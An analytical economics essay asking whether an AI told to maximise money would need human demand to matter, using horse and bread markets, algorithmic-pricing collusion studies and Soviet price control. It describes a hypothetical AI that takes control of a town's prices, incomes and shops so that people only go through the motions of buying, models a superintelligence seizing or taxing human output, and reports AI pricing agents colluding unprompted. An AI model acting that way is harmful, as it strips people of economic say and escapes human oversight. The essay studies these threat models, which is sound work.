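# When human buyers set prices and when they only go through the motions: what a money-maximising AI would need from people

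## Markets, prices and an AI told to make money

Economists explain most prices by supply and demand, meaning how much sellers will offer at each price and how much buyers will take. Because buyers' wants affect prices, some people have hoped that an artificial intelligence (AI) whose only goal is money would have a selfish reason to look after humanity, since it could hardly grow rich without customers. Others reply that an AI powerful enough to run the whole market could keep its customers and make their wants irrelevant. Both positions depend on how and when buyers influence prices.

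### How buyers move a price

Asmundson, in *Price*, a primer from the International Monetary Fund, uses tomatoes at $2.00 a pound. At a higher price farmers will bring more tomatoes to market and shoppers will buy fewer. Somewhere in between, the amount on offer equals the amount that shoppers want, and economists call that the market-clearing price. A farmer who asks more than this has tomatoes left over at the end of the day. One who asks less runs out and has to turn customers away. If all the customers come to like tomatoes more than they used to, the market-clearing price rises. (A bad harvest raises it too, with no change in anybody's tastes.)

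In perfect competition, the textbook extreme, there are many identical sellers and many identical buyers, newcomers can enter freely, and nobody can affect the price. Asmundson's *Supply and Demand* describes each buyer in this case as buying more as long as the satisfaction from one more unit exceeds its price. Economists call such a buyer a price-taker. It can seem puzzling that buyers have any part in setting the price if each of them takes it as given.

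The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk explained prices with the example of a horse market, which Mises Daily's *The Mystery of the Marginal Pairs* retells in dollars. Ten people each want to buy one horse, and eight each have one to sell.

| | Most the buyer would pay | Least the seller would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | $10 |
| 2 | $28 | $11 |
| 3 | $26 | $15 |
| 4 | $24 | $17 |
| 5 | $22 | $20 |
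| 6 | $21 | $21.10 |
| 7 | $20 | $25 |
| 8 | $18 | $26 |
| 9 | $17 | |
| 10 | $15 | |

At $13 all ten buyers want a horse but only two sellers will sell, so the buyers bid against each other. As the price rises, buyers drop out and sellers come in, until at $21.05 five buyers face five sellers and the bidding stops. The fifth buyer is the marginal buyer, the one who would drop out first if the price kept rising. The sixth buyer and the sixth seller don't trade, but they also limit the price. It has to lie between $21 and $21.10, because below $21 the sixth buyer would come back and there would be too few horses, and above $21.10 the sixth seller would enter and there would be too many.

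Most changes in a single buyer's limit would not affect the price. If the keenest buyer's limit fell from $30 to $25, the price would stay the same. But if the sixth buyer's limit rose from $21 to $23, six horses would sell instead of five, at somewhere between $21.10 and $22. If all ten buyers came to value a horse at $4 more than before, the price would settle between $24 and $25. In a market with a million buyers, the limits lie so close together that no single person's limit matters noticeably. Each buyer is a price-taker, but together they set the price, because a shift in many people's limits still moves it.

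Even a monopolist has to consider buyers when it sets its price, because it can't control how many of them will pay it. Asmundson supposes a monopolist that earns five cents on each of 100,000 units, or $5,000. Cutting the price by a penny would bring in 1,000 more sales and $40 more profit on them, but lose $1,000 on the units it was already selling. The monopolist therefore keeps its price, because the cut would attract too few extra sales. It would cut the price if doing so brought in 50,000 more.

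The most a buyer will pay depends on money as well as desire. Even *Mises Daily*, which firmly supports the market, gives an example of this. Two people want the only horse for sale. Frida, a farmer, needs it to plough the field that feeds her family, and can pay up to $28. Jane wants it for riding and gets it because she can pay up to $30, perhaps because she is richer. Economists define demand as what people would buy at each price, given both their wants and their purchasing power, which is the amount of goods and services their money can buy. A person who badly needs something but has no money therefore has no demand for it in this sense.

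Most people get their money from work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the present economy as mostly humans producing for other humans, with consumer spending at around 70% of US gross domestic product and payments for labour near 60% of it for over a century. People can reliably buy a coffee mainly because someone will pay for what they can do. If they lost their wages and had no other income, their demand for coffee would disappear, even if they wanted it as much as ever.

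### Consumer sovereignty

Consumer sovereignty is the idea that buyers direct what an economy produces through what they buy. The economist William Harold Hutt defined it in 1936 in *Economists and the Public*. In his definition, consumers are sovereign as long as they have not, as citizens, given political institutions "for authoritarian use" the influence they hold through their "power to demand (or to refrain from demanding)". According to Desmarais-Tremblay's *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty*, Hutt treated it as an ideal against which economists could measure different economic systems, not as a description of any actual economy, and the idea drew on an analogy between buying goods and voting. The reviewer for *The Economic Journal* admitted to not understanding what the phrase meant.

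Hutt's definition is about power. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, notes that Hutt was concerned with who should direct a free society's resources and gave only passing attention to whether sovereign consumers end up better off. Later writers often treat these two questions as one, which is easy to do because people who can steer production will usually steer it towards things they like.

*Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) applies the voting analogy to AI. It considers an economy in which no human takes part in production or management, and gives that economy the goal of maximising consumption weighted by market price. The goal is the sum of pᵢxᵢ over all goods i, where xᵢ is the quantity of a good that reaches consumers and pᵢ is the price at which human consumers would buy exactly that quantity. Goods that consumers never buy directly, such as engines that go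 only to carmakers, add nothing to the sum. McAllester regards the economy's response to purchases as a form of alignment with human values, and grants that the rich have more "voting power" than the poor. On this account, prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income.

McAllester includes human buyers in the definition of the price, so an economy that pursues this goal has to attend to what people want. An AI simply told to make money has no such definition to work from.

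### The self-limitation argument

Suppose the trustees of an investment fund put an AI in charge of it and tell it only to make the fund's balance as large as it can. Nothing in the instruction is about people. It gives the AI a monetary objective, which is a goal scored by an amount of money. In other cases the amount could be a market valuation or a quantity of purchasing power, and the choice of measure matters a good deal.

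Companies already tell AI systems to make money, on a small scale. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a language model $500 and a simulated vending machine, and tells it that only its bank balance after a year will count. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tops the leaderboard with an average of about $15,500 over five runs. The customers are also simulated, and how much they buy depends on factors such as the price, the weather and the day of the week. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop with real money in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, under instructions to generate profits.

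A vending machine earns nothing if nobody wants a drink. Scaled up from one machine to the whole economy, that observation becomes an argument that a money-maximising AI would limit itself:

1. The agent wants money.
2. Money has worth only because people want what it buys.
3. So the agent needs people whose demand counts.
4. People's demand counts only if they fare well.
5. So the agent will keep people well.

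The argument's appeal is that, if it holds, the trustees' AI could be wholly indifferent to human beings and still protect them as a means of making money. Line 1 restates the instruction. Line 2 assumes that a trillion dollars on an empty planet would be only a number in a file, because there would be nobody to accept it and nothing to spend it on. Line 4 draws on the familiar business observation that sick, frightened or destitute people make poor customers. Lines 3 and 5 are inferences, so the argument depends on whether the other three lines are true and whether the inferences follow.

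The closest relative in the scholarly literature reaches a similar conclusion by another road. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models an AI far stronger than any government, which puts no weight on human welfare and wants something that people produce (zinc, in the example). If people cannot escape it, the AI can seize everything now, which pays S once. But people who have lost everything have little reason to go on producing, so each later period yields only a smaller amount s. Or it can tax, taking T every period and leaving people enough to make further work worthwhile. Write δ for the weight, between 0 and 1, that the AI gives to the next period relative to the present one. Taxing then pays at least as well as seizing when

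δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With S = 10, s = 2 and T = 6, the AI taxes if δ is at least one half. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be patient enough to pass such a threshold, and uses the economist Mancur Olson's term "encompassing interest" for its stake in human output. By the same reasoning, a patient slave owner would provide enslaved people with food, healthcare and education if that raised the long-run yield.

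In Thompson's model people are protected by what they make, whereas in the self-limitation argument they are protected by what they want to buy. The objection is to the second claim.

### The objection: prices that are already fixed

Here, a controller is any actor, such as a state, a firm or an AI, that can fix a market's prices or its buyers' budgets, wants or alternatives. The objection is that a controller could keep people buying and selling at prices it had already fixed, so that money kept its value in name only.

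Suppose the trustees' AI controls a town of 10,000 people. It runs a mint that credits each resident with 100 tokens a week. It also owns every shop, has set the price of a loaf at 2 tokens, and has planned the bakery's schedule years in advance. The residents spend their tokens on whatever is on the shelves, and a million tokens a week flow into the fund. If everyone in town then grows sick of bread and longs for fish, the loaf still costs 2 tokens and the bakery bakes as many as before. The residents have nothing else to spend their tokens on, so the million still comes in. An observer would still see wages, shops, queues at the till and a balance that rises every week.

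The economist Jean-Pierre Landau, writing in the Taipei Times, argues that money is valuable because its holders are free to choose what to do with it, and recalls the nineteenth-century firms that paid workers in scrip that only company stores would accept. Landau also imagines an AI taking over how resources are allocated and income is distributed, and suggests that the best sign of such a takeover would be money becoming irrelevant to economic life. The town is harder to judge by that sign, because money there no longer guides anything, yet people still count it out every day.

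Two labels help to distinguish the town from the horse market. Genuine price-setters are people whose wants, taken together, change prices or what is produced, even if no single person can move a price. Ritual participants buy and sell, but no change in their wants would change prices or what is produced. These descriptive labels differ from the standard vocabulary. In Asmundson's primer, a "price setter" is a seller with the power to name a price to a buyer who cannot bargain, so the tomato shoppers are price-takers. They are also genuine price-setters in the sense used here, because the price rises when they all come to like tomatoes more. Ritual participants can be sincere. A resident of the town may be truly hungry for the loaf she buys, but her hunger has no effect on what it costs or on how many loaves the bakery makes.

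The distinction casts doubt on line 2 of the argument, that money has worth only because people want what it buys. The tokens have an official worth, printed on the price list, that doesn't come from what the residents want, and an AI scored on the number of tokens would have no reason to care. The distinction also casts doubt on the inference in line 3. If the fund's balance can grow from the spending of ritual participants, the AI needs at most that people pay, not that their demand counts. Without line 3, the conclusion that the AI will keep people well doesn't follow.

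Line 4, that people's demand counts only if they fare well, is a separate matter, because people can influence prices without faring well, or the reverse. The controller of the town might feed its residents well even though their wants changed nothing. Frida's need for a horse did affect the price, since she would have kept bidding below $28 and Jane could not have bought the horse for less, but Frida still went home without one.

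## How to tell whether human demand sets a price

The horse market and the controlled town can look alike, since in both people hand over money and take goods home. One way to tell them apart is to imagine a change in what people want, hold the controller's decisions fixed, and see whether prices or output would move. The buyers are genuine price-setters if some change in wants would move either, and ritual participants otherwise.

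### Ten buyers and five loaves

Ten people each want one loaf of bread. A loaf is worth 10 to the first person, 9 to the second, and so on down to 1. Each person buys if the price is no higher than what the loaf is worth to them. The bakery has five loaves today. As in the horse market, bidding settles the price where the number of buyers equals the number of loaves. Here that price is between 5 and 6, and the five people who value the bread most buy it.

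Now suppose everybody wants bread twice as much, so the values run 20, 18, 16 and so on down to 2. The same five people buy, but they pay between 10 and 12. The price has doubled although only what people want has changed, so these buyers pass the test.

Suppose instead that an authority fixes the price at 3 and delivers five loaves a day. Eight people want a loaf at that price, so the loaves have to be allocated some other way, such as by lottery or by queue, as in Soviet shops. When the values double, nine people want a loaf instead of eight, but the price is still 3 and five loaves still arrive. These buyers therefore fail the test, even though the five who get bread are glad to have it.

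The decree alone would not have made the buyers' wants irrelevant. If bakers could make a loaf for 2 and were free to sell as many as they liked at 3, they would bake eight loaves before the change and nine after it. The price would stay the same, but people's wants would still affect how much bread bakers made. The authority would have to fix output as well as price, as the AI in the town did when it planned the bakery's schedule years ahead.

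When the price is itself one of the controller's decisions, holding those decisions fixed should mean holding fixed how the controller decides, while letting the price move. One official might print 3 on the price list whatever happens, while another looks at the queue every evening and raises the price until the queue is gone. Both have chosen a number on any given day, but if the second official keeps the same rule while the values double, the price climbs to between 10 and 12, as it did when people bid freely. Buyers who face the second official therefore do set prices, but only for as long as the official keeps the rule. An AI that priced goods by watching demand could likewise stop watching if something else paid better.

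### The four things a controller can fix

A controller can fix prices, budgets, alternatives and wants. Prices are the most visible of these, and the other three affect what people are able or willing to pay.

Suppose first that nobody decrees a price, but each of the ten buyers has a budget of exactly 4 a day, all of it paid by the controller. Nobody can bid more than 4, however much they want a loaf. Seven people will pay that much for one of the five loaves, so the price is 4. If their values double, nine people will pay 4 and the price stays the same, as it would under a decree. But if the original values halve, only three people still think a loaf is worth 4, and the price drops to between 2.5 and 3. The buyers can lower the price but can't raise it above 4. A single imagined change in wants can therefore miss a link between wants and price that another would reveal, so it is worth trying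 several, including a fall in demand and a switch to another good.

A change in budgets can also look like a change in wants. If the controller doubled everyone's pay, the price would rise from 4 to between 5 and 6, even though nobody wanted bread more than before. The test therefore has to hold budgets fixed and change only the wants.

The most that people will pay for a loaf depends on their alternatives. If a shop next door sells an equally good bowl of porridge for 4, nobody will pay more than 4 for bread. A controller that closes the porridge shop pushes the price of a loaf back up to between 5 and 6 without editing the price list or changing anyone's tastes. The price still responds to what people want, but at a higher level.

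Buyers' budgets and alternatives matter most when a controller fixes both. The town's residents had a fixed income and nowhere else to spend it, so the price of a loaf hardly mattered to the fund. The fund would have received the same million tokens a week whether a loaf cost 1 token or 5, as long as the residents spent everything they had.

Wants are the hardest of the four to handle because they are what the test varies. If a controller advertised bread until everyone valued it twice as much, the price would double, just as it did when tastes changed by themselves. It again helps to hold the controller's rule fixed. If the rule is to bring people's wants back to a chosen pattern whenever they stray from it, a change that starts with the people themselves soon disappears, and the price returns to where it was. If the controller advertised once and then left people alone, later changes in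 taste would move the price as usual.

### Sellers who name their own price

Many ordinary sellers choose their prices, but not all of them are controllers. Suppose a baker has a monopoly and can make loaves at no cost. At a price of 8, the baker sells three loaves and takes 24. Selling five loaves at 6 or six at 5 brings in 30, and at 4 the takings fall to 28. The baker therefore charges 5 or 6. If buyers' values double, the best price becomes 10 or 12 and the takings rise to 60.

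Economists call such a seller a price-maker, in contrast to a price-taker. Like Asmundson's monopolist, the baker can put any price on the label but can't control how many people will pay it. A price-maker controls the price only when it can ignore its buyers without losing anything, or doesn't mind the loss.

This bears directly on the trustees' AI. If it merely owned every bakery in a country and was scored on its takings, it would have the same reason as the baker to track what people will pay. Monopoly alone doesn't break the inference that the AI needs people whose demand counts. It takes something stronger, such as the town's combination of fixed incomes and nowhere else to shop. (Tracking demand is no kindness, of course. The values might have doubled because the potato crop failed, and the monopolist would double its price all the same.)

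Costs produce the opposite hard case, in which demand matters but the price doesn't move. Suppose many competing bakers can each make any number of loaves for 4 apiece. The price is 4, because a baker who asked for more would lose all the customers to a rival. When the value buyers place on the loaves doubles, the price is still 4, but sales rise from seven loaves to nine. The test has to cover output too, because the price alone wouldn't show the buyers' influence. Such cases may be common. The Polish economist Michał Kalecki thought costs determine prices in manufacturing and services, while demand determines them for farm produce and raw materials.

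If the same bakers form a cartel and act as one seller, the price depends on demand again. With a cost of 4 a loaf, the cartel earns most at a price of 7 or 8, where its profit is 12. After the buyers' values double, it earns most at 12 or 14. The price therefore rises by at least half, whereas it did not change under competition.

| Arrangement | Price before | Price after values double | Loaves sold, before and after |
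|---|---|---|---|
| Five loaves, free bidding | 5 to 6 | 10 to 12 | 5, then 5 |
| Five loaves, decreed price | 3 | 3 | 5, then 5 |
| Five loaves, each buyer has only 4 to spend | 4 | 4 | 5, then 5 |
| Monopolist with no costs | 5 or 6 | 10 or 12 | 6 or 5, then 6 or 5 |
| Competing bakers, cost of 4 | 4 | 4 | 7, then 9 |
| Cartel, cost of 4 | 7 or 8 | 12 or 14 | 4 or 3, then 5 or 4 |

### What pricing software does to the link

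Sellers increasingly let software set their prices, and researchers have found that such programs can reach cartel-like prices without any agreement between people. The evidence mostly suggests that a market still responds to human buyers even when software sets every price and those prices are high.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put simple learning programs in charge of two competing firms in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a form of trial and error that keeps an estimate of how much profit each price will bring in each situation. They had no way to communicate and no instruction to collude. The researchers measured the outcome by

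Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π is the average profit per firm, πᴺ the profit under ordinary competition and πᴹ the profit if both firms acted as one monopolist. A value of 0 is therefore competitive and a value of 1 fully collusive. The programs ended up between 0.7 and 0.9, typically after hundreds of thousands of rounds. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own price too, and the two then crept back up over the next several rounds. In more than 95% of cases the cut lost money for the firm that made it.

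Buyers in this market can always buy nothing, and both ends of the scale depend on how readily they do so. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but rarely as high as a monopolist's. Calvano and colleagues also made the overall level of demand vary at random. The programs had to set prices before observing each change, so only sales could respond within a round. Average Δ fell from 85% to 80% with small changes and to 70% with larger ones.

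Large language models collude much sooner. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pairs of GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit, and within 300 rounds the agents were charging more than the competitive price. A later revision of the paper reports the same for GPT-5.2. The experiment also has a close equivalent to doubling the loaf values, because the researchers multiplied all money amounts by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs. Adjusted for scale, prices stayed above the competitive level. But the sellers' costs rose in step with the buyers' values, and the agents knew their costs, so the runs can't show whether prices followed costs or values.

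In the most telling experiment on this point, some of the sellers priced badly. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had four firms compete for 200 rounds, each run by a cheap language model. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. When all four firms used Claude, they got 79% of the way from competitive to monopoly profit on average. Gemini firms got 72% of the way and DeepSeek firms 24%. GPT firms charged the most, 2.62 on average, but earned less than they would have under competition because so many buyers left.

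In four of the twenty all-Gemini runs, demand had almost no influence on the price. Every Gemini firm opened at 3.00, before it had seen any sales, and in those four runs the firms stayed there. Lee notes that the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but each firm was earning less than half of the competitive profit. Under the experiment's demand formula, about 93% of buyers purchase nothing at 3.00, compared with 24% at the monopoly price and 2% at the competitive price. So the sellers could ignore the buyers when they chose a price, but their sales and profits still depended on them. A firm scored on money would have had a strong reason to change its price if it had worked out why it was earning so little.

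Collusion among machines may also be less robust when sellers differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that it is harder to sustain when some agents are less patient than others, because they gain more from undercutting now. Lee's mixed markets were not reliably less collusive than the uniform ones, although the market with one firm per model was less collusive.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Adoption raised margins only at stations that had local rivals. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, an earlier summary of the same research, put the average rise at about 15%, and at almost 40% in the small markets where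 every station had adopted. The researchers had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices, including how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and local weather. The stations whose margins rose after adopting the software therefore also seem to have followed market conditions more closely.

Recessions provide a natural experiment in how prices respond to a large fall in demand. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) compares American landlords who used pricing software with similar landlords who didn't, from 2005 to 2019. In the slump of 2008 to 2010, landlords with the software charged lower rents and filled more of their apartments. In the recovery, they charged higher rents and had more vacancies. Their rents therefore followed demand more closely. A recession changes what people can afford more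 than what they want, so this is evidence about demand as a whole, and only indirectly about wants.

The same landlords also seem to have priced as a group. Calder-Wang and Kim found that a model in which users of the same software maximise their joint profit fits the rents better than one in which each maximises its own. They found no such pattern between users of rival programs, and they don't claim to have detected an agreement. Their paper estimates that joint pricing raised rents by $25 per flat per month, but their slides dated six days later (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) give $53, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

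A little arithmetic shows how a group of sellers can raise prices while still depending on demand. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which sales change when the price rises by 1%. The White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) used estimates of −4.79 for a single apartment building and −1.93 for all of them together. Tenants can easily move to the building across the road, but they have fewer places to go if every building raises its rent. In CEA's *The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing in Rental Housing* (2024), the second figure applies to an extreme case in which every rental apartment in San Francisco uses the same program. For a seller with price p, cost c and elasticity e, the textbook rule for the most profitable price is

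(p − c) / p = 1 / |e|.

The rule gives a margin of about 21% of the rent for the single building and about 52% for the whole group. Collusion changes which elasticity goes into the formula, but that elasticity still depends on how tenants respond to rent. If tenants became more willing to leave, the colluding landlords' most profitable rent would fall.

The rule also shows how a cartel might turn into a controller. As people's alternatives disappear, the elasticity shrinks in size. At 1, the formula makes the margin equal to the whole price, and below 1 every further price increase raises profit. Lee's simulated market would behave similarly if its buyers could no longer refuse to buy. Four firms that raised their prices together would then lose no sales, and only the experiment's price cap of 5 would limit the increase.

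### When human demand counts for a little

In all these examples, the answer to the test is yes or no. But people's wants can also move a price by so little that it hardly matters.

The link between people and their own purchases can weaken. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) consider proxy buyers, programs that choose purchases for people and may misjudge what they want. They warn that such mistakes could decouple prices from preferences. The danger goes away if each buyer is small relative to the market and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. It remains if the mistakes all lean the same way, for instance because a third party has manipulated the programs. Suppose every proxy in the loaf market values a loaf at 2 more than its owner does. The price is then between 7 and 8 instead of between 5 and 6. If people come to value bread twice as much, it rises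 to between 12 and 14 instead of between 10 and 12. Both prices are too high, but the price still changes with what people want. A proxy that ignored its owner's wants would break the link altogether.

People's influence on prices also shrinks when they hold less of the wealth. In a simple model, each buyer i has wealth wᵢ and always spends the same share sᵢ of it on food. If one unit of food is for sale, its price is total spending on food, the sum of wᵢsᵢ over all buyers. Each buyer's taste for food therefore affects the price in proportion to their wealth. This is the unequal "voting power" that McAllester says the rich have, and it works the same way whether the richer buyers are people or machines.

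Let total wealth be 100, and let there be one unit of food and one unit of computing for sale. Humans spend 80% of their wealth on food and the rest on computing. Machines, which might come to hold wealth by running businesses, for example, spend 5% on food and 95% on computing. If humans hold an amount H of the wealth, the price of food is

0.80 × H + 0.05 × (100 − H).

Food goes to the buyers in proportion to what they spend on it.

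| Wealth that humans hold, out of 100 | Price of food | Share of the food that humans get | Rise in the price of food if humans want it 10% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 72.5 | 99% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 12.5 | 64% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 5.75 | 14% | 1.4% |

In the last column, humans raise the share of their wealth that they spend on food by a tenth, from 80% to 88%. The last two columns match because, in this model, human spending as a fraction of all spending on food determines both how much of the food people get and how strongly their wants move its price, so measuring either one is enough to know the other.

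Food becomes much cheaper from the top row to the bottom, but people end up with far less of it because their wealth falls faster than the price. The model also keeps the quantities fixed. Food costs more than two and a half times as much as computing in the first row, and about a sixteenth as much in the last. If producers could turn farmland into sites for data centres, they would have more and more reason to do so, which would leave less food.

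People pass the test even in the last row, because nobody has fixed a price or an output and the price of food moves when people's tastes change. In the first row, a company that sold all the food and all the computing would get 90 of its 100 in income from humans. In the last row it would get 1, so it would keep 99% of its income if it stopped selling to humans.

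## Prices written by an authority

The AI's controlled town is imaginary, but the Soviet Union ran something like it on a very large scale for about sixty years. Officials set the prices in state shops and planners decided what factories made, while ordinary people earned wages and chose what to buy with their cash. Shoppers could rarely change an official price by wanting a product more, but their wants did have effects elsewhere, unlike the town residents' longing for fish.

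### How the state set retail prices

In January 1927 the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, met to review a campaign to cut the retail prices of industrial goods. Harrison (2006), in *Prices in the Politburo, 1927*, studies the verbatim minutes. The leaders hoped that cheaper goods would raise workers' real wages and give peasants a reason to sell more food to the state. A similar campaign in 1923 had seemed to work, but factories then had spare capacity and could produce more when demand rose. By 1927 they had much less, and people already spoke of a "goods famine".

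The government nevertheless chose fabrics, leather, nails and iron for 10% price cuts, apparently because traders' markups on these goods were the highest. The markups were probably high because the goods were scarce, so cutting their prices would lengthen queues the most. Finance ministry experts had advised letting prices adjust freely. According to Harrison, the leaders discussed prices almost entirely as a way of dividing income between buyers and sellers, not as a way of matching demand to supply.

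The state then suppressed most private trade, and price-setting became routine administration. Officials could use a turnover tax to raise the shop price above what the factory received, or a subsidy to lower it below that. Garvy (1977) explains in *Stabilization Policy and Monetary Equilibrium* that they varied the tax from product to product. According to tables in Carleton University's *Prices, Labor Market, Finance, Credit, External Economic Relations in CPE*, alcoholic drinks brought in 41.9 billion rubles of turnover tax in 1989, and the state spent 39.8 billion on subsidies for meat and milk products.

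### Money that followed the plan

A Soviet tractor factory with a million rubles in its account could not buy steel without an allocation from the planners. Once it had one, the bank moved the rubles to match. Economists call such money passive because it records transactions decided elsewhere and does not influence what is made or who gets it. In *Money in the Soviet Administrative Command Economy*, Nakamura (2010) explains that each enterprise kept its account at a single branch of the state bank, Gosbank, so the bank could watch every payment. Enterprises paid each other by transfer and could draw cash only for wages. The law banned them from lending to each other, but they did so anyway by leaving bills unpaid. Such credit financed between 13% and 24% of state firms' liquid assets in the years for which Nakamura gives figures, from 1950 to 1990.

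Households used cash, which they could spend without permission. A family with 20 rubles could choose between shoes and potatoes, provided the shop had both. Money was active here, because it affected which family got which goods. It had much less effect on how many shoes the factory made.

Money also had some influence on work. In 1986 the average monthly wage was 318 rubles in the fuel industry and 135 in health care, and a difference like that can attract people only if they have some choice of job and rubles are worth having. Ellman (2018), in *Money, Prices and Payments in Planned Economies*, concludes that cash, like propaganda or repression, was a tool for getting people to work hard for the leadership's goals. The money in enterprise accounts was a means of carrying out the plan and checking that managers were following it.

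Ellman's conclusion gives a reason for a controller to care whether people value its currency. The Soviet leadership needed people's labour, and wages that bought nothing would have been a poor way to get it. The trustees' AI would not have this reason if machines did all the work.

### Where the unmet demand went

In the loaf market with a decreed price of 3, doubling everyone's desire for bread only lengthened the queue, but waiting is also a cost. Suppose that the five loaves go to whoever waits longest and that everybody's time is worth the same. The wait will then grow until only five people still think a loaf is worth it. Before the doubling, the wait costs each buyer between 2 and 3 in lost time, so the full cost of a loaf is between 5 and 6, the same as under free bidding. After the doubling, the wait costs between 7 and 9, which raises the full cost to between 10 and 12. The buyers'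 desire for bread therefore still affects its full cost, but the increase is in lost time, which nobody receives.

Economists call it repressed inflation when people have more money than the goods on sale can absorb at official prices and the authorities don't let those prices rise. (Garvy notes that Soviet usage banned the word "inflation" for the domestic economy.) It could begin with a bad harvest, a delayed factory, or wages that grew faster than planned. According to Nakamura's figures, the total wage bill grew by an average of 5.1% a year between 1966 and 1988, compared with 4.2% in the annual plans.

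Anyone who could get goods at the official price could resell them for more. In 1927 private traders were already buying state goods cheaply and reselling them for whatever people would pay. Harrison points out that consumers may then pay as much as they would have without the price cut, with the difference going to the trader instead of the state.

The best numerical record of the gap comes from the collective-farm markets, where peasants legally sold food at prices that buyers could influence. The Carleton University tables compare these prices with those in state shops.

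| Collective-farm market | 1940 | 1970 | 1980 | 1985 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All goods, as % of state price | 175 | 168 | 257 | 263 | 294 |
| Meat and poultry, as % of state price | 155 | 185 | 239 | 253 | 284 |
| Potatoes, as % of state price | 328 | 183 | 360 | 351 | 379 |
| Share of retail trade, % | 14.3 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

Shoppers who queued for state potatoes and also bought from peasants could push up the peasants' prices but not the state's. The premium they paid peasants doesn't show what potatoes would have cost if the state had freed all prices. The peasant markets were small by 1970, their food may have been fresher, and their customers had rubles to spare partly because state food was so cheap. But the rise from 168% to 294% in nineteen years is hard to explain without growing unmet demand in the state shops.

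Retail price subsidies seem to have made the shortages worse. *Causes of repressed inflation in the Soviet consumer market* finds that they did so by leaving households with more purchasing power and by widening the budget deficit, and puts them at 4% of state budget spending in 1965 and 20% in the late 1980s. Enterprises added to the shortages by obtaining consumer goods without permission.

Some people kept their money. Households saved 6.6% of their disposable income in 1985 and 12.5% in 1989, and their money and other financial assets grew from 228 billion rubles in 1980 to 488 billion in 1989. Part of this was ordinary saving, but Kim (1997), in *Soviet Household Saving Function*, found that an indicator of shortages helped explain how much households saved between 1965 and 1989, which suggests that some saved because they couldn't find anything to buy.

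Others paid bribes. In the loaf market, an official price of 3 leaves room for a bribe of 2 to 3 a loaf, and an official price of 1 leaves room for 4 to 5. The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny inferred that the managers of a socialist industry would always want low prices and low output, because shortages would maximise what they could collect in bribes. Harrison and Kim, in *Plan, Siphoning, and Corruption in the Soviet Command Economy*, report that evidence from the Soviet archives does not support this. Bribery was one result of the shortages, but that doesn't mean managers created them to collect bribes.

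*Shortages and the informal economy in the Soviet republics, 1965–89* finds that shortages and the illegal and semi-legal economy reinforced each other, presumably in part because goods diverted from shops were no longer on the shelves. The size of this economy is uncertain. One set of estimates puts underground income at 5% of Soviet national product in 1965 and 10% in 1980, compared with about 13% in Sweden and 11% in Italy in 1978.

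Soviet officials could see much of this. Garvy describes them as trying to keep the amount of cash low enough to avoid both persistent queues and collective-farm prices far above the official ones. When shortages became chronic, they sometimes raised the output of scarce goods above the plan, changed the assortment that factories made, or spent more foreign currency on imported consumer goods. To that extent, shoppers' wants affected output, and shoppers were not only going through the motions. This influence was slow, though, and depended on an official deciding to act.

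### Did passive money have any value?

If rubles couldn't move resources, they might seem worthless. Soviet textbooks once claimed that the ruble's value was secure because it had an official gold parity. Nakamura rejects this, since nobody could exchange ruble notes for gold at that rate.

Western economists disagreed about how much money mattered in the Soviet economy. Garvy saw it mainly as a unit of account, though an indispensable one, because the economy was too complex for barter or vouchers. He also cites the view that any economy that pays workers in general purchasing power has at least an implicit monetary policy. Nakamura argues that money with value can by definition induce somebody to hand over something for it, so it must have some influence on who gets what. The Soviet authorities clearly worried about the stability of money, and they would have had little reason to if it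 had no influence.

Nakamura tested the question on official statistics that mostly run from the 1920s to 1990. Bank loans to enterprises had no reliable effect on the amount of cash in circulation, so the separation between the two kinds of money seems to have held. The demand for cash was hard to predict, and models that used the previous year's figures explained at most 16% of its changes. Cash had little connection with real production. Where a connection appeared, more cash went with less output, which Nakamura attributes to the inflations of the early 1930s, the Second World War and the late 1980s. Nakamura concludes that neither "passive" nor "active" accurately describes Soviet money.

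These tests measure whether the total quantity of cash affected total production. They can't show whether a ruble was worth anything to the person holding it, and they leave out illegal trade, where some of the most eager spending took place. A ruble could have had real value to a family, because shops and peasants would give food for it, even if the number of rubles in circulation had almost no effect on what the factories made.

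This partly supports the second line of the self-limitation argument, that money has worth only because people want what it buys. Households valued rubles for the food and shoes they could buy. But the state decided how much food and how many shoes to offer for those rubles, so the money's value depended on people's wants even though those wants did not control prices.

### Playing at markets

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued from 1920 onwards that a socialist economy could not calculate rationally, because without private owners trading machines and materials there would be no market prices for them. The Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed a way round this in 1936 and 1937. According to Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange*, the government would own the major industries and a central planning board would adjust their prices until supply matched demand.

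Mises Wire's *Tell Everyone to Behave in a Market Sort of Way* quotes a fuller summary by the economist Paul Sweezy. The board begins with its best guess, probably the prices it has inherited, and tells all managers to treat them as correct. Each manager must produce at the lowest average cost and choose the output at which marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, equals the price. If a price is wrong, a shortage or a surplus appears, and the board adjusts the price and checks again.

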